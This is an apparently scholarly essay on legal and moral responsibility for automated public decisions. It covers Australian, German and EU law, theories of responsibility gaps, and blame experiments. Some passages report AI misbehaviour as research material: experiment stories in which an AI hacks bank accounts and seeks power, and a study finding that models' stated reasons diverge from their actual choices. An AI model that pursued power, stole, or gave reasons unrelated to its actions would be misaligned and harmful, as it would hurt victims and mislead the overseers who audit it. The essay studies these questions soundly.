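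The majority had reason to be cautious, because Parliament gave the power to waive interest to officials who would consider the grounds for doing so, and public money should not be lost because of a badly worded template. But the test favours the agency, which controls both the template and the best evidence of what its officer was thinking, while Pintarich had only the letter. The majority regarded the facts as unusual, which they may have been in 2014, but they would be normal in a fully automated office. No official there forms a conclusion about any individual case, so on a literal reading of the test the office never makes a decision unless a statute provides otherwise.

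That result can also harm someone who receives a refusal letter. She could argue that the letter had no legal force and ask a court to order a proper decision. But under Australia's main judicial review statute, she normally has to identify a "decision" for the court to review, and the agency could reply that there was none.

### Treating the program's output as the minister's act

Australia's parliament had already dealt with this problem in migration law. Section 495A of the Migration Act, added in 2001, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under listed parts of the law. The minister is then "taken to have" made whatever decision the program produces. Lawyers call this a deeming clause because it requires everyone to treat something as having happened, whether or not it did. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act does the same for the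 head of the social security department.

This solves the immediate problem for a visa applicant. There is a decision, it is legally attributed to a minister whom she can take to court, and she has the same rights of appeal as if an official had read her file. Section 495B also allows the minister to replace certain computer-based decisions with more favourable ones.

The law treated officials' decisions as the minister's long before it did so with software's output. In *Carltona*, a 1943 case about a requisitioned factory, the English Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants could exercise a minister's powers in the minister's name. The court reasoned that no minister could take every decision personally, and that the minister would answer to Parliament for them all. Treating the decision as the minister's was partly a fiction too, since the minister might know nothing about the factory.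 But an official had considered the matter and could explain the decision. In the housing case, the caseworker who considered the brother's payments is the equivalent official. If a program refuses the claim and a statute deems the refusal to be the minister's, nobody may have considered those payments.

Under section 65 of the Migration Act, the minister must grant a visa if "satisfied" that the applicant meets the conditions, and must refuse it otherwise. When a program checks whether a passport number appears on a list, treating the result as the minister's satisfaction is a fiction that does little harm. The fiction is harder to defend when the condition is that the applicant genuinely intends to leave the country and a statistical model has scored that intention at 0.4. It is then much less clear what a court should examine, because the minister had no belief about the applicant and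 the score is not a reason.

A deeming clause identifies a decision owner, meaning a named official or office that answers for a decision regardless of the tools used to make it. If the owner is a minister, a court can order the minister to reconsider, and a parliamentary committee can ask why the minister approved the program. But the clause does not identify the person who wrote the rule or chose the threshold, and the minister may be unable to find out.

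Britain's Social Security Act 1998 goes slightly further. Under section 2, a computer may make the decision if an officer is "responsible" for its operation. But that officer might only be responsible for keeping the system running and have no say over how it defines "regular" support. Neither the British nor the Australian provision requires the agency to record who approved the rules.

Section 495A does set one useful condition, that the program must operate "under the Minister's control". This is easy to satisfy when departmental staff write fixed rules and test each change, but harder when a supplier can replace the agency's language model. If refusals rose after such a change, an applicant could argue that the minister no longer controlled the program and that the clause did not apply. If she succeeded, she would have an output that might not be a decision, as Pintarich did, but unlike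 Pintarich she would want it to have no effect.

### Where German law permits full automation

Germany limits the kinds of decision that a machine may make. Since 2017, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a fully automated ruling only if another legal provision permits it and an official would have had no discretion. The section also bars full automation where officials have what German lawyers call a margin of assessment, which means that courts will not fully re-examine their judgements, as in the grading of an exam.

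German lawyers would probably say that the word "regular" in the housing case does not require a person to decide the claim. They usually reserve "discretion" for a choice between outcomes, such as whether to award an optional grant. In their view, a vague word in the conditions for a benefit normally has one correct interpretation, and a court can replace the agency's reading with its own. Section 35a could therefore permit a program to define regular support as three payments in six months, provided another provision allowed the automation. A court would examine that definition only if a claimant sued.

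Section 35a would not govern a German housing allowance, because social benefits have their own procedural rules in the tenth book of the Social Code. Section 31a of that book does not ban automating discretion, and it permits full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. German tax law has a similar rule, under which anyone who writes an explanation in the designated field of the return gives the tax office a reason to involve an official. In the housing case, such a field would let the woman explain that her brother had helped with a broken boiler and did not intend to keep paying.

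An authority that has issued a ruling under the Administrative Procedure Act cannot disown it as easily as the Australian tax office disowned its letter. Section 48 restricts the withdrawal of an unlawful ruling that granted money if the recipient relied on it and the reliance deserves protection. This deals with the majority's concern in Pintarich more fairly than denying that a decision exists, because the authority can correct mistakes but has to take account of the person who acted on them.

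The main weakness of section 35a is that it applies only to full automation. Finland's law on automated decisions also keeps cases that need individual judgement with officials, but any such rule depends on where automation ends. An agency that cannot lawfully automate decisions on a discretionary grant can have an officer approve 200 proposed refusals in a morning, and each refusal will formally count as a human decision.

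### When a score is itself the decision

The EU Court of Justice looked past that kind of formality in December 2023. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, had scored a woman's ability to repay debts, and a lender refused her a loan. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. It described the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision.

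Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions, including where national law authorises such decisions with suitable safeguards. In a case about credit scores produced by the German agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal of a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, applicants would lose their protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it.

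The case concerned a bank loan, but Article 22 also applies to most public bodies. If a housing agency suspends nearly every claim that a vendor's model scores above 0.25, a claimant could argue that the vendor's score was the decision that stopped her money. Her argument is much weaker if investigators first clear most of the flagged claims with a phone call. The Court did not say how often the recipient must follow a score for it to count as the decision, so an agency that follows one in 70% of cases cannot be sure whether it does.

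Under SCHUFA, a claimant can also face two decision-makers. Data protection law may treat the vendor's score as a decision, while administrative law treats the agency's suspension of the claim as one. This helps her if the vendor can explain the score and the agency can pay the claim, though she may need two sets of proceedings to get both the explanation and the money. The agency must still meet its own duties even if the vendor has duties too.

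### The same claimant under each rule

Two versions of the housing case show the differences most clearly. In both, an automated system sends the woman a mistaken letter. In the first, the letter grants the allowance, and she signs a lease because of it. In the second, the letter refuses her the allowance.

| Rule | Mistaken grant | Mistaken refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Pintarich majority | The agency may disown the letter if no official reached that conclusion. | The refusal may have no legal force, but she may struggle to have it reviewed. |
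| Deeming clause | The grant counts as the minister's decision, and the agency needs a legal power to reverse it. | She can appeal as if an official had refused her. |
| Section 35a | The grant is a ruling, and her reliance on it may protect her. | She can challenge the error, and also the automation if the law did not permit it. |
| SCHUFA | Article 22 gives her little help in keeping the money. | She may have rights against whoever produced the score, even if an official signed the refusal. |

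Only the Pintarich rule lets the agency benefit from the absence of a human decision. A deeming clause is openly a fiction, but it is better for the woman in both versions because it stops the agency from using its own automation as a defence. However, it doesn't settle whether the agency should have automated the judgement, which is the purpose of section 35a. A legislature could combine the two approaches by treating every automated output as the agency's decision, restricting the kinds of judgement that agencies may automate, and requiring the minister's written arrangement to name the official who approved the rules. The woman could then appeal against the refusal, and the tribunal would know which official to ask about the rule on three payments in six months.

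## Is there a real gap in responsibility, or only a badly designed office?

A statute can treat a program's decisions as a minister's own, as Australia's Migration Act does. An applicant then knows whom to take to court, but it is still unclear whether the minister, or anyone else, deserves blame when the program gets her case wrong. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame for the mistakes of certain machines. They call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. Others reply that somebody chose to use the machine, and that an agency that cannot identify that person is badly organised.

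### The argument from control

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among different actions. This principle works well for ordinary machines, because the maker passes control to the user by supplying an operating manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't explode in normal use.

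Matthias's second premise was that machines which learn while they work break this arrangement. He imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed, and nobody in the building had told it to ignore the 34th floor. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to blame anyone for the lift's behaviour. He also thought society could not give up such machines, because simpler programs could not handle the tasks, so it would have to live with the gap.

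Much government software falls outside this argument. Matthias himself held programmers responsible for every error in a conventional program, a category that includes the fixed rules that settle Dutch tax returns. Many risk-scoring models also stay the same between updates, so analysts can at least test them before release. The argument fits better if a fraud model retrains every night on the agency's latest cases, or if an AI agent chooses its next step based on what it finds in a claimant's file.

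Even then, somebody controlled whether the agency used the system. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling adaptive lifts without advertising the dangers, though he adds that there may have been no safe alternative. That may be true of sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower, but a housing agency has an obvious alternative, since caseworkers decided such claims for decades. A director who replaces them to save money takes a foreseeable risk with other people's rent, and can be blamed for it even if nobody could have predicted which tenant would lose out. In government, then, Matthias's argument depends less on how machines learn than on whether the agency could have managed without them. It will become more persuasive if agencies let their caseworkers go and can no longer return to the old method.

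### Hidden people and missing people

Eight years before Matthias, Helen Nissenbaum explained the loss of accountability without assuming that machines learn. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by doing something faulty, but four barriers make them hard to find. Two are the problem of many hands and the habit of excusing errors as bugs. The third is that people blame the computer and, once they have one explanation, tend to stop looking for others. The fourth is that software companies insist on their rights as owners while their licences disclaim liability for what the product does.

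Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet caused the death but intended nothing. People easily make this mistake in an office where a computer does work that a responsible official used to do. A clerk who tells a tenant that "the system" refused her claim may be right about the immediate cause, but the tenant still does not know who set the system up.

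Matthias thought that sometimes no one is responsible, whereas Nissenbaum thought that someone usually is, but that the way companies make and sell software conceals who. The difference affects what a government should do, because better records and stricter liability can expose a responsible person only if such a person exists.

### Blaming the person nearest the machine

An agency can always close a responsibility gap on paper by naming someone as responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, described what happens when that person had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

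One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Yet the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but chose not to shut down the reactor. The presidential commission called for better control rooms, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

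Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. Her other example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Two accidents cannot show how often this happens, and both involved operators in an emergency. The equivalent in a benefits office would be a caseworker who approves 200 proposed refusals in a morning. Every file names her, but not the manager who set that number. Unlike the plant's operators, she has months to object, which gives her somewhat more responsibility than they had, unless she would lose her job for objecting.

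### Agency laundering

Blame can also move away from people who had plenty of control. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), begin with an invented university department whose chair wants to abolish a subject without angering the colleagues who teach it. She fills a committee with people who want the same thing and hands it the decision. When the teachers complain, she tells them the committee decided.

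On their definition, people launder their agency when they are morally responsible for something but give a process or technology a part in causing the outcome. They credit it with a quality such as neutrality or reliability, which obscures their own part in causing the outcome, and as a result they fail to account for that part properly. Because the definition requires this failure, it does not cover every use of software. A public body that openly explains what it used a system to do, and why, is not laundering its agency.

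Their clearest government case is the Houston school district, which in 2012 began using a statistical model to find and dismiss ineffective teachers. The model, made by a private company, estimated each teacher's contribution from pupils' test results. Over three years the district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores because the method was secret. The district would not correct mistakes, because changing one score meant paying to rerun the whole analysis and might alter everyone else's. It defended the model as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, which is not the same as a teacher's effect on that progress. The American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that most studies find this effect to be small. A federal court sided with the teachers on due process in 2017.

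Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. The judge mentioned that Loomis had scored as high risk on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had also given independent reasons, and it barred trial courts from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this kept responsibility with the judge. That seems generous because, as they acknowledge, a judge might read the score first and then find reasons to match it, and an appeal court would see only the reasons.

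Responsibility laundering, in which a responsible person hides behind the machine, can look identical from outside to a real responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible. An official who says that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do may be describing a real gap or may be laundering. Anyone who wants to avoid blame therefore benefits when others believe in responsibility gaps.

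### Why Schmitz and Bryson blame the design

Schmitz and Bryson worry that this belief can be self-fulfilling, because an agency that thinks AI is bound to be unaccountable may buy a system that keeps no proper records. Their own argument has six steps:

1. A democratic bureaucracy is legitimate only if responsibility for what it does leads back to people who answer to the public.
2. Rewards and penalties hold that chain together, so anyone who carries responsibility in it must respond to them reliably.
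3. AI systems do not, because anyone with access can reset how they respond.
4. AI systems therefore cannot carry any of the responsibility, and people must carry all of it.
5. Engineers and managers are able to build systems and offices in which people can do so.
6. Where responsibility disappears, the cause is therefore the way somebody designed the system or the office.

Bad design produces an ethics sink, where a machine seems responsible for the outcome and no person answers for it. Suppose tenants complain about the housing agency's "assistant", and the agency apologises for the assistant's behaviour and promises to retrain it. The complaint seems to have been dealt with, but nobody has asked who decided that the assistant should count money from relatives as income.

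Schmitz and Bryson propose three rules to prevent this. The first is to maintain clear and just lines of human accountability, which must also cover vendors and consultants. The people held accountable need both the freedom to decide and something to lose, unlike someone in a moral crumple zone, who has something to lose but not the freedom to decide.

Under the second rule, people must be able to check that a system's output is correct and appropriate, at least within a range of certainty set in advance. Similarly, a manager can judge a subordinate's work without understanding the subordinate's brain.

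The third rule allows AI only where it harms neither legitimacy (the faithful execution of the law) nor stewardship (the long-term ability of state institutions to serve the public). The two can conflict. A system that applied a new minister's policy to every claim overnight would carry out instructions faithfully but remove the officials who might have questioned them. Schmitz and Bryson expect the conflict to be rare because they think most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in the other. They also suggest testing whether a hostile government could quickly turn a system against the public.

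The step about penalties is open to challenge, since some officials are not bothered by a reprimand, and a company can be held responsible although it cannot be jailed. But the argument only requires that whoever is responsible responds to penalties in a way that nobody can easily switch off. People do, and companies do through their owners and managers. A larger difficulty is that the first four steps show that machines cannot carry responsibility, but not that people can carry it for a machine's work. Whether people can do so depends on the fifth step, and therefore on whether they can check what the machine produces.

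### Can people always check the result?

Schmitz and Bryson argue that a bureaucracy can always do such checking, provided it still works from laws people can read and produces results people can read. The claim holds for their example of comparing two documents. Finding the disagreements a system missed requires reading both documents in full, but an office can do that for a sample of cases and estimate how often the system misses one.

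The claim is much less secure for predictions about a person. Suppose a visa office receives 10,000 applications and uses a statistical model to estimate how likely each applicant is to overstay. It refuses the 2,000 applicants who score above 0.6. If about 70% of them would have overstayed, as the model estimates, the office has wrongly refused about 600 people, but if the true figure is 20%, it has wrongly refused 1,600. The office's records would look the same in both cases because none of the 2,000 travelled, so officials could read every score but couldn't check whether the scores were accurate.

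The office could learn more by admitting 100 of the refused applicants at random, though this might be hard to defend in parliament. If 70 of them overstayed, the rate for all refused applicants would probably be between about 61% and 79%. That would still not show whether the office was right about any particular applicant it refused. Matthias anticipated this point in another footnote, where he wrote that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors and so no useful answer to the question of responsibility.

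He also doubted that expert checkers could solve the problem. In one of his examples, a machine diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. He argued that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the machine. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because checking an answer often takes far less work than producing it, as with the two documents. But experts can't check a refusal this way, because they can't find out what the refused visitor would have done.

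The second rule allows for some uncertainty, so the argument might be rescued if officials took responsibility for the policy instead of for the truth of each prediction. The minister would then have to defend refusing a group of people of whom roughly three in ten would have gone home on time, and Parliament can debate that. If the office has no evidence about the error rate, the rule implies that officials cannot properly take credit or blame for the results, and the office should not use the model. Government can usually avoid this kind of responsibility gap, because an agency that foresees one can decline to buy the system.

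The applicant may not find this satisfying, since the office refused her, not a group. A human visa officer who guesses at her intentions never learns whether the guess was right either, but unlike with the model, the applicant can ask the officer what in her file prompted the guess.

### Could a machine be accountable in some other sense?

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that a digital system can be a moral agent without being responsible. As Schmitz and Bryson present this view, the system can do something morally wrong, and people can censure it by modifying, disconnecting or deleting it. The view has practical appeal because staff could record that a program had acted wrongly and shut it down without first settling which human was at fault.

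Schmitz and Bryson reply that these measures are ordinary maintenance. The program has no aversion to deletion, and they think such measures no more hold it responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. The dispute is partly about words, since on both accounts people must steer the system. But the choice of words matters in public. If the housing agency announces that it has "held the assistant accountable" by deleting it, a journalist may not ask who approved the assistant.

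The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh proposed that moral status depends on social relations, so a being has it if people come to treat it as having it, whatever its inner nature. Schmitz and Bryson accept that this may describe how people respond to AI systems, but they object that companies can manufacture that response. A vendor with a large advertising budget and a charming interface could win moral status for its product, which they consider unacceptable for a system with power in government.

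A simpler reply is that Coeckelbergh's proposal is mainly about what people owe to a being, which philosophers call moral patiency, and people can owe something to a being that is not answerable for anything. They have duties to infants and dogs, for example, but neither can answer to a court. Even if citizens came to feel they owed Diella courtesy, it would not follow that Diella could answer for a tender.

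### Reasons that nobody has accepted

A language model can write an explanation, but *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. When a caseworker writes that four payments in six months are regular, she commits herself to that judgment. A tribunal can ask her to defend it, and she must treat the next tenant the same way or explain the difference. A model that generates the same sentence makes no such commitment. Schmitz and Bryson take this problem seriously and count handing explanation to a machine as a possible source of ethics sinks.

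The problem already arises in practice. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada officials, called referees, for whom generative AI could make written justifications very easy to produce. It asks whether thinking is a duty that a decision-maker cannot delegate. A complete ban on drafting help would be hard to defend, because judges have long used clerks, but a judge is expected to work through the argument in a clerk's draft before signing it.

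Nguyen and colleagues offer a partial defence of generated reasons, which they treat as evidence for auditors. They argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor gives and never sees the process inside anyone's head, so even a reason composed afterwards can be useful. However, their own experiments show a weakness in this argument. They trained three small language models on examples that justified breaking social norms. The models shifted towards self-interested justifications, but changing their standing instructions could override the effect. In all three, the stated reasons diverged systematically from the chosen actions. An auditor could therefore learn something about the people who trained and instructed a model from the reasons it generates, but should not assume that those reasons explain what it did. Officials can also give false reasons, but they can lose their posts if caught.

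In the housing case, the caseworker can make a generated reason her own by counting the brother's payments in the bank statements and deciding that she agrees. She cannot do this with a visa score of 0.7, because she could truthfully write only that people with similar data often overstay. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents, and that predictions nobody can explain compromise this. A minister who publishes the error rate and defends it in parliament has answered for the policy, but has not given the woman whose visa was refused a reason about her own case.

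## Does the public blame the machine instead of the government?

Even if only people can answer for a machine's work, the public may blame the machine, as one Facebook user predicted for Albania's Diella. That would help a minister only if people who blamed the machine also blamed the government less. Researchers test this by describing a harm to volunteers, varying whether a person or a machine caused it, and asking who is at fault. Their results conflict, partly because the researchers ask different questions.

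### Seeing a mind in software

Mind perception is psychologists' term for how people attribute mental abilities to others, including machines. Psychologists usually divide these abilities into agency, which covers thinking, planning and self-control, and experience, which covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. Perceived machine agency is the agency, in this sense, that people attribute to a machine. People tend to credit AI with some agency and almost no experience.

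Irrelevant details can change these impressions. *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, a set of three studies by Joo in PLOS One, used a case from Stanford, where an algorithm gave early Covid vaccines to only 7 of more than 1,300 resident doctors. Some participants read about an unnamed AI, while others read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Across this story and one about censored news, the human description raised average ratings of agency from 2.9 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale, and ratings of experience from 1.5 to 2.1. Both averages were still below the midpoint of 4, so the description made participants less sceptical but did not convince most of them that the software had a mind.

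The verbs used to describe an algorithm may also affect how human it seems. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues gave 737 Americans one of two accounts of the same hiring algorithm. The first described a tool that calculated which features of an application predicted good performance. The second said the algorithm got a feeling for the features it liked, formed opinions and selected people using its beliefs. On a 100-point scale, participants rated its likeness to a human at 20 after the first account and 40 after the second. The second account also compared the algorithm directly with a human being, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one verb. But a refusal letter stating that "the system considered your claim and decided" uses the same kind of language, and an agency could instead write "we applied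 the income rule".

Faces and voices are further cues. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave the algorithm in their laboratory experiment no face, voice or name because earlier research had linked human traits in machines to a greater willingness to hold them responsible.

### Blame on the AI and blame on its owner

In her first study, Joo asked 180 people to read about incidents in which an AI did something wrong, such as labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas. They divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale went with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 3 points less for the company. The programmer's and government's shares did not fall significantly. This was only a correlation, and people who see minds in machines may differ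 from others in many ways.

The Tay experiment tested cause and effect with 163 participants. They rated each party's blame on a separate seven-point scale, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less. Describing the AI in human-like terms raised blame on it by about two-thirds of a point but did not significantly change blame on the programmer, the company or the government.

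In the last study, Joo went back to asking participants to divide 100% of the responsibility. The 101 participants read about a video service that showed violent clips to a three-year-old. When the AI was described as "Tony", who liked to play the guitar, its share rose and the company's fell, each by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The company still received more blame than the AI. The evidence for both changes is weak, because Joo used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction. The results just passed the usual 5% threshold, and would not have passed it with ordinary two-tailed tests.

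The two kinds of scale can make the same opinion look different. Suppose a tenant rates the housing agency's blame at 80 out of 100, then learns about the agency's "assistant" and rates the assistant's blame at 20. On separate scales, the agency's rating stays at 80. If she has to divide 100% of the blame between them, the agency's share drops from 100% to 80%, although she is as angry with it as before. A minister who fears losing an election should care about the separate rating.

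Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, also found that people judge machines and their makers by different standards. Across three studies with 1,153 participants, they measured how much people blamed AI decision-making systems, their designers and their users. When a system's stated reason for a decision was race or gender, participants blamed the designers and users more but did not blame the system more. How much they blamed the system depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who did blamed it about as much as they blamed the designers and users. This suggests that people can blame a machine without blaming its owner any less.

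### When the AI chooses how to do the job

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) varied what an AI system did rather than how human it seemed. About 160 people in Britain and the United States read one of three stories in which an AI stole money by hacking bank accounts. In the first, the user told it to make money by hacking. In the second, the user told it only to make money, and the AI chose the method. In the third, the AI also set the goal, because it had begun to seek power. Participants rated how much the AI and the user each caused the loss and how much each deserved blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

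| | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame on AI | Blame on user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Blame shifted sharply towards the AI once it chose the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The second story is the closest to an AI agent in a government office. An official who tells an agent to allow "a reasonable time" for documents has set a goal and left the method open, as the user did. But the user was a private person with no reason to expect a crime, whereas an official has a duty to consider how an agent might treat claimants. Readers might judge the official more harshly for neglecting that duty.

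People still expected more of humans than of machines. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the banks. Participants rated that person's blame at 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

Participants also blamed the user less when the story described the AI in more detail. In the last study, a language model planned the theft and a separate software tool carried it out. When the user had set only the goal, blame on the user was 28, compared with 50 when the story treated the AI as one system. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the software without lowering the user's rating. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were recruited in different rounds, and the later group was about eight years older on average. If the effect is real, an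 agency that describes its software as a chain of models and tools could receive less blame for the same outcome, even if the description is accurate.

### Three experiments on public decisions

None of those stories concerned a government office. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose convenient results afterwards. Participants judged a public organisation after either an AI algorithm or a human had discriminated in providing a service. They held the organisation no less responsible when the algorithm had discriminated than when a human had. The researchers concluded that public bodies cannot escape responsibility for discrimination by delegating the work to AI.

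A Chinese experiment suggests the opposite. Tao, Wan and Wen (2025), in *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, asked 1,098 citizens about administrative errors. Participants blamed the authorities less when AI had made the error or an official had made it with AI's help. The second result matters more for most agencies today because it suggests that involving an official does not necessarily shift the blame back to the government. Participants blamed the authorities more when they also learned how deserving the victims were.

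In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy tested a concern raised by legal scholars that judges who follow an algorithm's advice can blame the algorithm if something goes wrong, while judges who reject the advice will take extra blame. The researchers gave two samples, of 923 and 1,842 Americans, a story in which a judge releases a repeat drunk driver on probation and he kills a pedestrian while driving drunk again. Depending on the version, the judge decides alone, or follows or rejects advice from a probation officer, an algorithm or both.

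Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm slightly more than one who decided alone, by about 9% of the length of the scale. Rejecting the algorithm's advice raised blame by about 6%. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects, so the effects were not specific to the algorithm. Participants also put some blame on the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

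The increases were small, and in a second study with a new sample, following the algorithm made no significant difference either way. The second study also suggested that some people blame a judge who follows advice because they think the judge has given up the duty to use independent judgement. If so, they might hear "the computer advised it" as an admission of fault. But a human judge always made the final decision, so the result may not hold for a benefits office where software settles the claim without an official.

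### When an outside company built the algorithm

Participants in the Dutch experiment held the organisation more responsible when it had developed the discriminating algorithm itself than when an outside company had. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that outsourcing could therefore weaken accountability. The comparison is between two algorithms, so it does not by itself show that people judge an agency more leniently for discrimination by a bought algorithm than for discrimination by its own staff.

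The participants' reaction is understandable, since an agency knows less about a system it did not build. But the agency still chose the supplier, accepted the contract and deployed the system. If voters overlook those choices, buying software becomes politically safer than writing it, even when the agency could more easily inspect and correct software it wrote itself.

Carro and Lagnado found something similar when they added the AI's developer to their bank story. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that might have revealed the danger. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, although it was far removed from the theft. They also lowered their ratings of the user, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. Blame moved more easily between human parties than from humans to the machine, so a minister under pressure may deflect more blame by pointing to the vendor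 than to the software.

The supplier's reputation can also affect how people react. Bigman and colleagues told participants that a hiring algorithm had discriminated against women, and described its maker either as a hostile workplace for women or as a company run by women that paid both sexes equally. Outrage averaged 5.8 out of 7 in the first case and 5.0 in the second. An agency that buys from a respected firm might likewise face less outrage when the product fails.

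### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

Bigman and colleagues call people's milder reaction to discrimination by machines the "algorithmic outrage deficit". In their main test, 770 Americans read about a technology company that hired almost no women. Some read that a human resources specialist had given women lower ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm had. Outrage averaged 73 out of 100 for the human and 61 for the algorithm, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The first 240 recruits had shown no significant gap, so the team registered a larger sample and found a significant gap. Further tests, including one on a sample chosen to resemble the British population, also found gaps, of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations.

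Participants were less outraged by the algorithm because they thought it was less motivated by prejudice than the specialist. Once the researchers accounted for this statistically, the difference in outrage disappeared. Ignorance of technology does not seem to explain the difference, since among 155 workers at Norwegian technology firms, the gap was larger for those who said they knew more about AI.

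The effect was much less clear when participants judged the company. Before they heard of any discrimination, they were angrier with a company that used an algorithm to screen applicants (24 out of 100) than with one that used a person (11). Afterwards the figures were 65 and 60, and the difference was no longer significant. People seem to have objected to the algorithm from the start and then reacted less strongly to what it did. In another of the studies, participants compared two companies directly and judged the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly for discrimination, but also praised it less when it hired more women.

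Law can make the difference larger. Bigman and colleagues asked 225 men whether a company was liable for intentional discrimination. Support for liability averaged 67 out of 100 when a human had discriminated and 49 when an algorithm had. Liability required proof of intent, and a company may use a biased algorithm without intending to discriminate. A claimant would do better under a law that based liability on the effect on women, whether a person or an algorithm caused it.

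Participants who read the human-like description of the hiring algorithm saw the algorithm as more prejudiced, as the researchers expected, but average outrage was 52 in both groups. Bigman and colleagues suggest that human features also encourage trust and forgiveness, which would cancel out the extra anger. So giving a government's AI a name and a friendly manner might draw blame to it, as in Joo's studies, without making the public angrier about what it did.

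### Punishing someone who delegated to a machine

In an experiment with 149 people at a German university, Feier and colleagues used real money to measure blame, rather than relying only on what participants said. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether to rely on their own answers or hand the task to an agent. For some the agent was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The result decided whether a third person received a payment. That person could then reward or punish whoever had made the choice by up to €4.

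People who failed still received a small reward on average. When the agent was an algorithm, people who failed by themselves received €0.85, and those whose algorithm failed received €1.30. When the agent was human, people who failed by themselves received €0.73, and those who delegated to someone who failed received €0.83. Only the difference in the algorithm case was statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that machines may help people escape punishment.

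The experiment does not sufficiently support that conclusion. The researchers tested each difference separately, but the conclusion depends on whether delegating to a machine helps more than delegating to a person. The two differences are about 35 cents apart, with a standard error of about 27 cents calculated from the published p-values, so chance could easily have produced the gap. The result is a reason to run a larger experiment, and Feier and colleagues describe it as a first indication.

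### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Country | Whom or what participants judged | Measure | Effect of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | Netherlands | A public organisation | Responsibility for discrimination | No reduction |
| Tao and colleagues | China | Government authorities | Blame for an administrative error | Less blame |
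| Ozer and colleagues | United States | A judge with an algorithm's advice | Blame for a fatal mistake | No reduction |
| Bigman and colleagues | Mostly United States | An act of discrimination | Outrage | Less outrage |
| Feier and colleagues | Germany | A person who delegated a task | Money given or taken away | Possibly less punishment |

Differences between the countries, such as how each public sees its government, may well help explain the Dutch and Chinese results. But the Chinese study measured blame for an error, while the Dutch study measured responsibility for discrimination. Only an experiment that used the same scenario in both countries could separate these explanations.

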